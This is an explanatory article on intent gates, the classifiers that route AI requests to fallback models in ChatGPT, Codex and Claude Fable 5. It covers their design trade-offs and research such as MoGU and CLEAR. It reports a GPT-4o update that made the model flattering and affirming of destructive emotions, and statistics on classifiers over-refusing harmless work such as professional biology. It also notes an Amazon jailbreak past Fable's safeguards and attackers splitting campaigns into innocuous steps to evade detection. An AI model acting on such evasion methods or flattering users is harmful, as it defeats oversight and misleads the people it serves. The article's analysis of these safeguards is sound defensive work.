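# Risks of letting an intent classifier choose which version of a model answers

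## What an intent gate is

An intent gate is a classifier that sits between the users of an AI product and the models behind it. It scores each request for signs of danger or distress, and the score determines which model replies. OpenAI uses intent gates in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic uses one for its Claude Fable models.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 to turn a known flaw in a web server into working attack code. A smaller AI system, the classifier, scores the request for signs of cyber harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The request scores 0.8, above the operator's threshold of 0.5 (both numbers are invented), so Fable 5 doesn't answer. The same text goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which replies. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer who has switched on this handover gets back a single response that names Opus 4.8 as the model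 that answered, marks the handover, and labels the reason "cyber". A request for help with sorting a list might have scored 0.02, and Fable 5 would have answered it.

In symbols, let x be the request, g(x) the classifier's score and t the line, or threshold. M is the main model, which answers in the ordinary course of things, and F is the fallback model. The system's answer A(x) is then:

A(x) = F(x) if g(x) ≥ t

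A(x) = M(x) if g(x) < t

The fallback model, F, answers every request that scores at or above the threshold, t, and the main model, M, answers the rest. The gate consists of g and t. M and F are versions, which can be separate models or variants of the same one. A single handover from M to F is a reroute. The gate and its versions make up the gated system, which is what the user interacts with.

Real systems are more complicated than the formula because they can have several classifiers. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing language in which many signals score the same query, each with its own threshold, and rules map the results to models. In its example, a question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both signals fire because their thresholds are 0.5, and the question goes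 to the mathematics model because the mathematics rule has priority, even though the science score is much higher. Fable 5 also has several classifiers, and the category that fires determines what happens next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8.

The formula also doesn't cover a switch made partway through an answer, which Fable 5's classifiers can trigger. If the text is already streaming to the user, Anthropic has the fallback model continue from the partial output, so the finished reply comes from two models. Without streaming, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

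A gate makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless request that the gate reroutes. A miss is a harmful request that the gate lets through to the main model. With the classifier held fixed, raising t produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. (Whether a score of 0.8 really corresponds to harm in eight cases out of ten is a question about calibration.)

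A published false-positive rate can leave out many of the harmless people whom a gate turns away. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope that Anthropic has set for it. That scope includes dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's example of dual use is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If the gate reroutes a harmless request from a chemist doing similar work today, the reroute is a false alarm in the ordinary sense but not under Anthropic's definition.

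### Four choices in every design

Anyone who builds an intent gate has to decide what to score, what unit of use each score covers, how the model versions differ, and whether to tell the user.

Few gates score intent itself. Fable 5's biology classifier works largely by topic, so a request about virology or toxicology can trip it whatever the user's purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) comes closer to purpose by instructing its classifier to summarise the request's core goal before labelling the request safe or harmful. Even so, the label reflects only apparent intent, a guess based on the words on the page. ChatGPT's gate looks for something different, and OpenAI gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what would send a conversation to another model. The score can also draw on more than the latest message. Anthropic runs its checks over everything Fable reads, including files,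 stored memory and web search results, so a user can trip the gate with text that somebody else wrote. OpenAI has worked on letting its cyber safeguards consider context across conversations.

The unit a gate judges, such as a message or an account, determines how much one verdict affects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that its gate works "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that Codex began with checks on whole accounts. Users could regain the stronger model by joining a trusted access programme, which relaxes the gate for people who verify their identity. OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases. Account-level verdicts are also slow to undo. OpenAI tells users that giving a mistaken block a thumbs-down does not immediately lift it.

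Fable 5 sits in between, and it shows that a gate can score one unit and act on another. The classifiers score each request, but after a reroute Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and sends later turns of that conversation directly to the same fallback model without trying Fable 5 again. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that when several AI agents share a session, only the agent whose request triggered the classifier changes model, and the others stay on Fable 5.

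Versions can differ in capability, willingness or manner. A gap in capability is the simplest to reason about, because if the fallback model cannot write the exploit, it matters less whether somebody talks it into trying. The Codex gate relies on this by sending suspicious traffic to a model with weaker hacking skills. A gap in willingness means that the fallback model is equally capable but declines more often. A difference in manner is a difference in how the answer treats the person. OpenAI's reason for sending distressed users to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before replying, was that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. "Fallback" refers only to the order in which the models are used, and in this design the fallback model is, if anything, the more capable one.

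Systems vary in how much they tell the user, from labeling every rerouted answer, as Fable does, to naming the active model when the user asks, as ChatGPT originally did.

### What a gate is not

A refusal comes from the main model itself, which has been trained to decline certain requests without a second system. In Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran classifiers separately as an addition. A model's refusal and a classifier's can be hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a model's own refusal as ordinary text and a classifier's as a special status code, whereas Bricken and colleagues write that both arrive under the same code and that the category label shows which classifier was responsible.

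A filter blocks a request without substituting another model's answer, so F(x) in the formula is just a fixed notice. The same classifier can act as a filter or a gate, depending on a setting. If a Fable user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without a fallback, whatever the setting.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) compares a model's own refusals with added filters, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Relying on its own refusals, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stopped 69% of the harmful prompts and let 98.5% of the harmless ones through. Adding filters around its input and output raised the share of harmful prompts stopped to 88%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts let through to 89.5%. In a related test, the share of harmful requests stopped fell from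 81.5% to 54% when the input filter recorded its verdicts without acting on them. A classifier that only logs its verdicts is a monitor, and it becomes a gate only when those verdicts change which version of the model answers.

Cost routers have the same mathematical form as intent gates. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys dozens of systems that send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. An early and influential design, *RouteLLM* (2024), estimates the probability that a strong model will give a better answer than a weak one, and calls the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold α. A gate uses the same rule with the probability of harm instead. But a cost router's mistake wastes money or produces a mediocre answer, while a gate's mistake either helps an attacker or underserves someone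 with a legitimate need. Turley compared ChatGPT's safety routing to the routing that already sent harder questions to reasoning models, and the two could look identical to a user who sees only that the model has changed.

The last lookalike is the mixture-of-experts network, where the shared word "routing" invites confusion. Such a network is a single model with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in each of its layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard form that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out, a small router in each layer multiplies the token's numerical representation x by a learned matrix W. It turns the results into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one per expert, and keeps only the k most probable experts. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, each weighted by its probability:

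y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

This routing happens separately for every token in every layer. Standard training rewards the router for helping the network predict text, without any labels for harm, and usually adds a term that spreads the work evenly across experts.

The network also doesn't contain a cautious expert and a bold one in any obvious sense. Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that some researchers think it is broad subjects such as biology or coding, while others think it is surface syntax. The paper itself argues for narrow, precise tasks. Lasy and colleagues tested the broad-subject view on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they took the 20 internal features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert devoted to a single subject would have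 produced one group. The experts averaged 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment, so they were more coherent than chance but far from specialising in a single subject.

Developers often fine-tune a finished network for safety, however, and that can change the router too. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that ordinary safety fine-tuning worked partly by steering dangerous inputs towards experts that were already safe. Restoring the original routing made the safety gains collapse. Such a router does part of an intent gate's job, although nobody set a threshold for it.

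### Two borderline cases

Some systems keep the model and change its instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which the system adds text to Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) if a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware. SAFESHIELD does something similar when a request suggests a risk of self-harm. Changing the instructions in effect creates another version of the model, even though the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay the same.

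Under the formula, however, response steering counts as a gate. Let F(x) = M(s, x), where s is the added instructions. The score still decides between two different behaviours, and the user can still suffer a false alarm. The steered and unsteered versions differ in willingness and manner but hardly at all in capability, because the model that answers still has the dangerous knowledge. A system prompt that is the same for every request doesn't count as a gate, because no verdict selects it.

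Age is the harder case. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists possible signals, including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the product and the age of the account. OpenAI moves accounts that look young into what its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as a separate experience, with stronger protections and different behaviour. OpenAI names no separate model for it, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts the principles for teenagers in the Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behaviour in general. Character.AI, which offers chats with invented personas, did give teenagers a separate language model, which its spokesperson called "more conservative", CBS News reported. It sorted users by the age they typed in. The company later decided to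 end open-ended chats for under-18s and launch an age-checking system, according to Nolan (2025).

Character.AI's first arrangement falls outside the definition because it chose the fallback model by looking up the user's declared age, without a classifier. ChatGPT's age prediction does use a classifier, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager experiences something much like a false alarm. But it estimates the user's age, not the intent of the request. A fifteen-year-old asking a harmless question about algebra still gets the teenage version, so the system's errors can't be sorted by whether the request was harmful. Age prediction is therefore better treated as a close relative of an intent gate, with the same machinery and a different target. The evidence on how people react to a switch or a wrong guess may carry over, but error rates for harm will not.

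When a system has a single model, anyone can study that model to learn what the system will help with and how it weighs a researcher's need against a stranger's safety. In a gated system, the answer depends on several components. Anthropic's biology classifier has its own written "constitution", a set of rules for telling permitted content from the rest, and Anthropic can rewrite it and retrain the classifier without changing Fable 5. SAFESHIELD keeps its moderation rules in a configuration file that the operator can edit without retraining anything. Turley's stated goal for ChatGPT was that every answer should follow the Model Spec, whichever model gives it. If Fable 5 would have helped a virologist, but the virologist got a thinner answer from Opus 5 because a third system scored the question above a threshold somebody had picked, it is unclear which component holds the system's values.

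## Three deployed gates and the case for them

OpenAI added a gate to ChatGPT in September 2025 and to Codex in February 2026, alongside the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a gate in June 2026. The three gates differ on all four design choices.

| | ChatGPT | Codex | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate scores | Sensitive or emotional content | Signs of high-risk hacking | Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model |
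| What one verdict affects | One message | Sometimes a whole account | One request, after which the conversation stays on the fallback model |
| Fallback model | A reasoning model or a variant of GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considers weaker at hacking | Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker in general |
| What the user learns | The model's name, if the user asks | A notice, at first only in a test version of the command-line tool | In the apps, a notice and a label on the answer |

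### ChatGPT

The ChatGPT gate followed months of trouble with GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to. The Decoder reported that an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering and submissive, to the point of affirming destructive emotions, and that OpenAI rolled the update back. That September, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations showing acute distress to a different model. By the end of the month, the trigger had widened to "sensitive and emotional topics", as Turley put it in the statement that Willison reproduced. Turley described a temporary switch, mid-chat, to a reasoning model or GPT-5.

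Users then found two variants that OpenAI had not announced, "gpt-5-chat-safety" and "gpt-5-a-t-mini". The second seemed to take prompts that might be asking for something illegal. In a technical review, a user called Lex found that the safety variant often answered harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Other users reported similar results. These reports are decent evidence that the safety variant existed, but readers can infer little from them about how often it answered across ChatGPT as a whole.

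It is unclear whether this routing still runs in December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention a second model in its account of conversations about self-harm. OpenAI tests whether Astra itself picks up signs of danger that emerge over several messages, with and without "safety context", a safeguard that gathers signals from across conversations. OpenAI may have retired the router or may have had no reason to describe it there.

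### Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the two tiers of the Codex gate. A fast classifier first decides whether text is related to cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model places it in OpenAI's taxonomy of cyber behaviour. In order of increasing severity, the categories are low-risk dual use, such as educational exercises; high-risk dual use, such as large-scale scanning or complex exploitation; and harmful actions, such as stealing data from somebody else's system. The gate monitors the user's prompts, the model's outputs and the tool calls, which are the commands a coding agent runs as it works.

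These verdicts determine which traffic goes to GPT-5.2, and they also count towards strikes against the account. Expert reviewers look at accounts that accumulate strikes. Logged-in users started with full access, and those who often used high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep it.

OpenAI looks at accounts because serious cyberattacks are campaigns of many steps. Scanning a network may be routine maintenance or the first step of an intrusion, and often only later activity shows which. But OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. One account may belong to a company that serves thousands of people through the API, the interface that other firms' software uses to call the model. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that one person's behaviour need not count against everyone else.

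The API also doesn't hand suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic crosses certain thresholds gets an error code and may lose access to the model for up to seven days. If its requests don't include user identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI relied more on blocking. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while it is streaming, and a separate check then either blocks the rest or lets it resume. OpenAI also trained Astra to work with two refusal boundaries, a standard one for ordinary accounts and a stricter one, which rules out most dual-use cyber help, for accounts it rates as higher risk. This is still a gate between two versions, which differ only in how willing they are to help. OpenAI described the handover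 to GPT-5.2 in the period of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it is uncertain whether Codex still hands over any requests.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors

Anthropic released one set of weights as two products on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to everyone, with all its classifiers on. Mythos 5 went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, with the cyber classifiers off. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. A user's credentials therefore determine which classifier gates are used to choose the model that answers.

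The launch announcement listed three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, the development of frontier AI models, with examples such as infrastructure for large training runs. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the first version of this fourth safeguard with an ordinary handover. Anthropic says it worries that Fable could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It also has a plain commercial interest in both distillation and frontier development, and its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models.

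When a classifier fires in the apps, Opus answers automatically and the user sees a notice. The API instead blocks the request by default and gives the developer's software a reason for the refusal in a standard category. The developer can write code to retry with another model, or opt in to a handover on Anthropic's servers. The different defaults make some sense, because a person can read a notice and decide how far to trust the answer, whereas a program built and tested around Fable 5 might pass on Opus's work without anyone noticing the label.

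App users can switch back to Fable from the model menu, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message first. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, so a request can fail there too.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in summer 2026, has a gate as well. It works in two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The first is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. Since the network has to compute them anyway, a probe is cheap enough to run on every request. Anything it flags goes to a second model, trained to judge the input and output. If p is the probe's score and q the second model's, each with its own threshold, the gate fires only when

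p ≥ t₁ and q ≥ t₂

Suppose the probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second model confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful requests and reroute 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmless ones. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but never receives the requests that the probe missed, so the builder has reason to keep the probe's threshold low.

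Opus 5's gate also applies to fewer kinds of request than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes classifiers that let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs. Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Biology questions don't trigger a handover, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5.

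Anthropic has continued to pair an open model with a restricted one. When Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, its counterpart Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, has the same gate as Fable 5 and 5.1. The main change since June is that flagged requests about biology and frontier AI development now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

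Hacking requests probably stay with the older model because Opus 5 is too good at them. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests, though not as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic seems to pick the strongest model in each category whose answers it is willing to give anyone. That choice has to change as models improve. Opus 5.5, a later and more capable model, has a biology gate like Fable's and sends flagged requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5 is therefore both a main model and a fallback, depending on the user.

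### The argument for a gate

Anthropic and OpenAI defend the Fable and Codex gates in much the same way. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The strongest model could help someone cause serious harm.
2. A classifier can detect the dangerous requests.
3. A weaker model's answer is better than a refusal.
4. Most sessions never trigger the gate.
5. So a gate allows the wide release of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release widely.

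ChatGPT's gate needs a different defence, because the ordinary model's knowledge isn't the danger there. OpenAI argues that the fallback model treats a vulnerable person more carefully. Not everyone gets the more careful model all the time, presumably in part because reasoning models are slower and cost more to run, and in part because many people preferred the old model's manner. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users attached to the old model complained that the new one was cold. The Decoder reported that some critics of the routing similarly felt patronised, and thought OpenAI was blurring child safety with restrictions on adults.

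### Danger and detection

The evidence of danger is stronger for some of these models than for others. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team that had them. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the level of cyber capability it calls High, but added the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. Seven months later, it put Astra at the next level, Critical, after Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems and developed working exploits for them.

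A sceptic can answer that an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, and this was true in at least one case from Fable 5's first month. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model, three days after launch. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

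Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had only reached the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still hasn't reached anything dangerous. In a follow-up post, Anthropic wrote that it wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and from generating exploits automatically. This is reasonable, but it means that the danger of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, depends on when it happens. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has the same property. A jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If a gate stays fixed while other models catch up, it protects less each month, while its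 false alarms still annoy users as much as before.

The claim about detection has a more basic problem, which Anthropic largely concedes. Criminals and security testers under contract both break into systems, raise their privileges and move to the next machine. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, neither of which a classifier can reliably determine from the request. An attacker can also split a campaign into small steps that each look like ordinary low-risk work, a problem that OpenAI lists among its remaining risks and calls under-studied.

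Both companies respond by giving the classifier an easier task. Anthropic blocks the whole category of high-risk dual use until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. OpenAI tracks patterns over time and investigates suspicious accounts. Their case then depends on the classifier recognising subjects in which bad intent would be dangerous, rather than bad intent itself. This is much more plausible, but the burden falls on honest people who work on those subjects.

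### A weaker answer or none

Anthropic called a reply from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This must be right for many users. Someone whose question about a blood test triggers a biology classifier would rather get a good answer from a slightly older model than a refusal.

Switching to a weaker model is less clearly right when the user needs the stronger model's extra ability. The weaker model may give a plausible but wrong answer to a problem the stronger one would have solved, and the user may not be able to tell. After a refusal, the user would at least know to look elsewhere. Anthropic responds to this problem by labeling the reply and letting users turn off automatic switching.

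A weaker answer also has to be weak in the right place. If the fallback model is nearly as good at hacking as the main model, the handover inconveniences honest users and costs an attacker little. OpenAI's own evidence on Codex is mixed here. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on simulated network attacks. Of the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 solved seven. But Irregular, a security lab that tested the models for OpenAI, got a different picture:

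| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 80% |
| Evasion of defences | 53% | 53% |

On these shorter challenges, the fallback model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the main model. Irregular ran the two in different software set-ups, which may explain part of the result, and OpenAI based its case for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as more dangerous on long, multi-step attacks. Still, switching to GPT-5.2 can't have much hindered someone who wanted help with a single exploit. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 looks better supported, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on exploit development.

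The comparison with a flat refusal also leaves out a third option, a partial answer from the main model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer high-risk dual-use questions this way, helping as much as it can while withholding the risky details. The user still benefits from the stronger model's understanding of the problem. The drawback, as with response steering, is that an attacker who persuades the model to ignore this training gets the risky details too. Astra's stricter refusal boundary has the same drawback, with monitors as a backup if the model is persuaded. Fable's handover avoids it as long as the classifier fires.

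### Who bears the cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. OpenAI likewise expected its Codex measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

An average like this can hide a group for whom the product barely works. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 sessions belong to professional biologists. If the gate fires in 90% of the biologists' sessions and 2% of everyone else's, it fires in 1,800 + 1,960 = 3,760 sessions, or just under 4%. The operator could truthfully say that 96% of sessions were untouched, even though 90% of the biologists' sessions were rerouted. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is real. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and after retuning the classifier that summer, it still described the model as not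 yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The average would also improve if the biologists left, because their sessions would drop out of the count.

The 95% figure also predates one of the classifiers. To get Fable 5 back online in July, Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the Amazon technique and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic responds to all these complaints by saying that the broad gate is temporary and that trusted access will serve the professionals the gate shuts out. OpenAI tells security researchers much the same.

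### Compared with what?

Whether gating is worth it depends on the alternative. For biology, Anthropic says the alternative was to delay releasing Fable 5 for "weeks or months" while it built a more precise classifier. It says programmers and analysts would have gone without the model in the meantime because of a subject most of them never ask about.

The length of the delay matters little to whether early release is worthwhile. If early release with a broad gate brings benefits worth b per month, and misses cause expected harm worth h per month, then releasing d months early brings benefits of d × b and expected harm of d × h. It is worthwhile if b is greater than h, whether d is one month or six. Anthropic has evidence for b from customers who reported finishing months of engineering work in days. The value of h is much harder to know because it depends on rare attacks that would do enormous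 damage, and a first few months without one would provide little evidence about it.

Anthropic also had options other than withholding the new model from everyone. It had released Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April and could have limited the new model to them too. Restricted release doesn't require guessing a stranger's purpose from the wording of a request, but it shuts out nearly everyone, including the great majority who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. A developer might also try to build a strong model that lacks the dangerous skill. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but reports that the model still came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities because it had become more capable overall. It stayed far behind at exploiting them. Leaving a skill out of training helps, but doesn't reliably prevent a model from acquiring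 it.

The companies combine a gate with restricted release. OpenAI planned to open Astra to the public but limit its most advanced cyber work, at first, to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded this would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own systems. OpenAI's tests show the size of that loss in one kind of defensive work, writing proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard safeguards and 92% under the settings for approved defenders.

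## Gates inside a single network

The gates in ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Fable pass a request to another version, which then writes the answer. Several research groups have instead put the willing and the cautious version inside one network, where a small component called a router sets how much each contributes. Some routers pick one version, as an ordinary gate does, while others can blend the two, for example 60% willing and 40% cautious. It isn't obvious what kind of answer a blend produces.

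### Mixing a glad and an unwilling responder

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first system of this kind. Its name stands for "mixing of glad and unwilling responders". It makes two versions of an ordinary chat model using low-rank adapters. A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the network's large weight matrices, so training only has to adjust the thin ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the matrix that MoGU adapts in each layer holds about 16.8 million numbers, and its adapter holds about 65,500.

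The training data came from 300 harmless and 300 harmful instructions, each with an accepting answer and a refusal. The glad responder learned to accept everything, and its training used only the harmful instructions, where a chat model is least inclined to accept. The unwilling responder learned to refuse everything from the harmless instructions alone. Write ℓ(answer | request) for the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives that answer a high probability. Training minimised the average of these fractions:

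glad: ℓ(acceptance | harmful request) ÷ ℓ(refusal | harmful request)

unwilling: ℓ(refusal | harmless request) ÷ ℓ(acceptance | harmless request)

Training can lower each fraction by making the wanted answer more likely or the unwanted one less likely.

Each adapted layer also has a router, made of two small networks that read the vector entering the layer. One produces a weight for the glad responder and the other a weight for the unwilling one, both between 0 and 1. For each token, the layer's output is

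o = w_glad · o_glad + w_unwill · o_unwill

where o_glad and o_unwill are the outputs the layer would give with only the glad or only the unwilling adapter in place.

Suppose the router picks weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Real layer outputs have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the base model's layer would output (2, 1), the glad adapter adds (1, −1), and the unwilling adapter adds (−1, 2). Then o_glad is (3, 0), o_unwill is (1, 3), and the mixture is

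0.6 × (3, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 3) = (2.2, 1.2)

The result is close to the base model's (2, 1) because the adapters in this invented example make roughly opposite changes, which mostly cancel. However, the two weights need not sum to 1. Weights of 0.6 and 0.1 would also shrink the base layer's contribution to 70% of its normal size.

With the adapters fixed, Du and colleagues trained the routers to make the right answer likely, meaning acceptance for harmless instructions and refusal for harmful ones. They added a penalty, counted twice, on the weights themselves:

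harmless request: |1 − w_glad| + |w_unwill|

harmful request: |w_glad| + |1 − w_unwill|

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.8 on a harmless request and 1.2 on a harmful one. The penalty reaches zero only when one responder has a weight of 1 and the other 0, so training pushes the router towards choosing one responder instead of blending the two. The penalty seems to be a large part of why MoGU works. Without it, the average rate of successful attacks on Vicuna, one of the test models, rose from 2.4% to 33.4%.

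MoGU mixes the responders only for the first five tokens of an answer, and the base model writes the rest. Du and colleagues reasoned that an answer that opens with a refusal will probably stay harmless, and that running the extra parts throughout would slow the model down. Every answer therefore still has a handover at the sixth token, but the base model continues the same text and shares nearly all the same weights.

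### How well it worked

Du and colleagues mainly tested three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon. They tried five kinds of jailbreak, with 50 or 100 prompts each, and also gave the models 800 ordinary harmless instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They used a similar list to measure the share of harmless requests refused.

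| Defence | Vicuna: attacks that worked | Vicuna: harmless requests refused | Falcon: attacks that worked | Falcon: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 3.63% | 70.6% | 3.13% |
| Separate classifier, used as a filter | 16.2% | 10.50% | 28.8% | 10.13% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 37.6% | 2.13% | 2.4% | 16.88% |
| SafeDecoding, which makes refusal words likelier | 16.0% | 39.50% | 1.0% | 97.13% |
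| MoGU | 3.2% | 2.05% | 11.0% | 4.88% |

MoGU has the best combination of few successful attacks and few refusals of harmless requests in this table, although two other defences stopped more attacks on Falcon. On Llama 2, which was already hard to attack, MoGU cut successful attacks from 2.8% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 14% to 16.5%. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, ordinary safety fine-tuning and SafeDecoding did slightly better than MoGU on average.

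Counting refusals can miss damage to answers that aren't refusals. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers to harmless prompts at 3.89 out of 5 without a defence and 3.68 with MoGU. The score with the classifier filter was almost the same as with MoGU (3.66), although the filter refused five times as often. Part of the drop with MoGU was in depth, which fell from 3.26 to 2.98.

*MoGUv2* (2025) revised the design to fix two problems. The original put a router in every layer, which added about 273 million parameters to Llama 2. Du, Fan and colleagues trained a probe on each layer, like the one in Opus 5's gate, and found that harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the later half of the network. They put routers only there, which cut the addition to about 141 million. The original routers also had to work with whatever internal states the fixed base model gave them, so *MoGUv2* adapts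 the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier words each word draws on, and trains them together with the routers.

MoGUv2 helped most on newer models. Qwen2 answered 6.1% of harmless requests with a refusal phrase as a base model, 31% with the original MoGU and 10.5% with MoGUv2. The original also lowered a reasoning model's score on school maths problems from 90.4% to 78.6%, even though it controls only five tokens. MoGUv2 brought the score back to 89.6%. But some small models still refused more than their base versions did. With Phi-3.5-mini, the share rose from 3.4% to 13.6%.

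The improvement on Vicuna is harder to judge because the two papers report very different refusal rates for the original MoGU. The 2024 paper found refusal phrases in 2.05% of MoGU's answers to harmless requests, while the 2025 paper reports 22.88% for MoGU and 6.75% for MoGUv2. Both used 800 harmless instructions from the same collection, and their figures for the base model differ by only about two percentage points. MoGUv2 is much better than the original if the 2025 figure for MoGU is used, but somewhat worse if the 2024 figure is used.

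### A dial and a switch

A mixture doesn't need two extreme responders. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the base model as the willing version and adds a single safety adapter, which a gate can turn up or down. If ΔW is the adapter's correction to a weight matrix W, and h is the vector entering it, the output becomes

h′ = (W + g(x) · ΔW) h

CLEAR uses a score g(x) between 0 and 1, as in the formula for an ordinary gate, but scales the adapter by that score instead of comparing it with a threshold. A request that scores 0.4 gets the adapter at 40% strength. The gate computes the score once, from the base model's processing of the prompt, and uses it for the entire answer.

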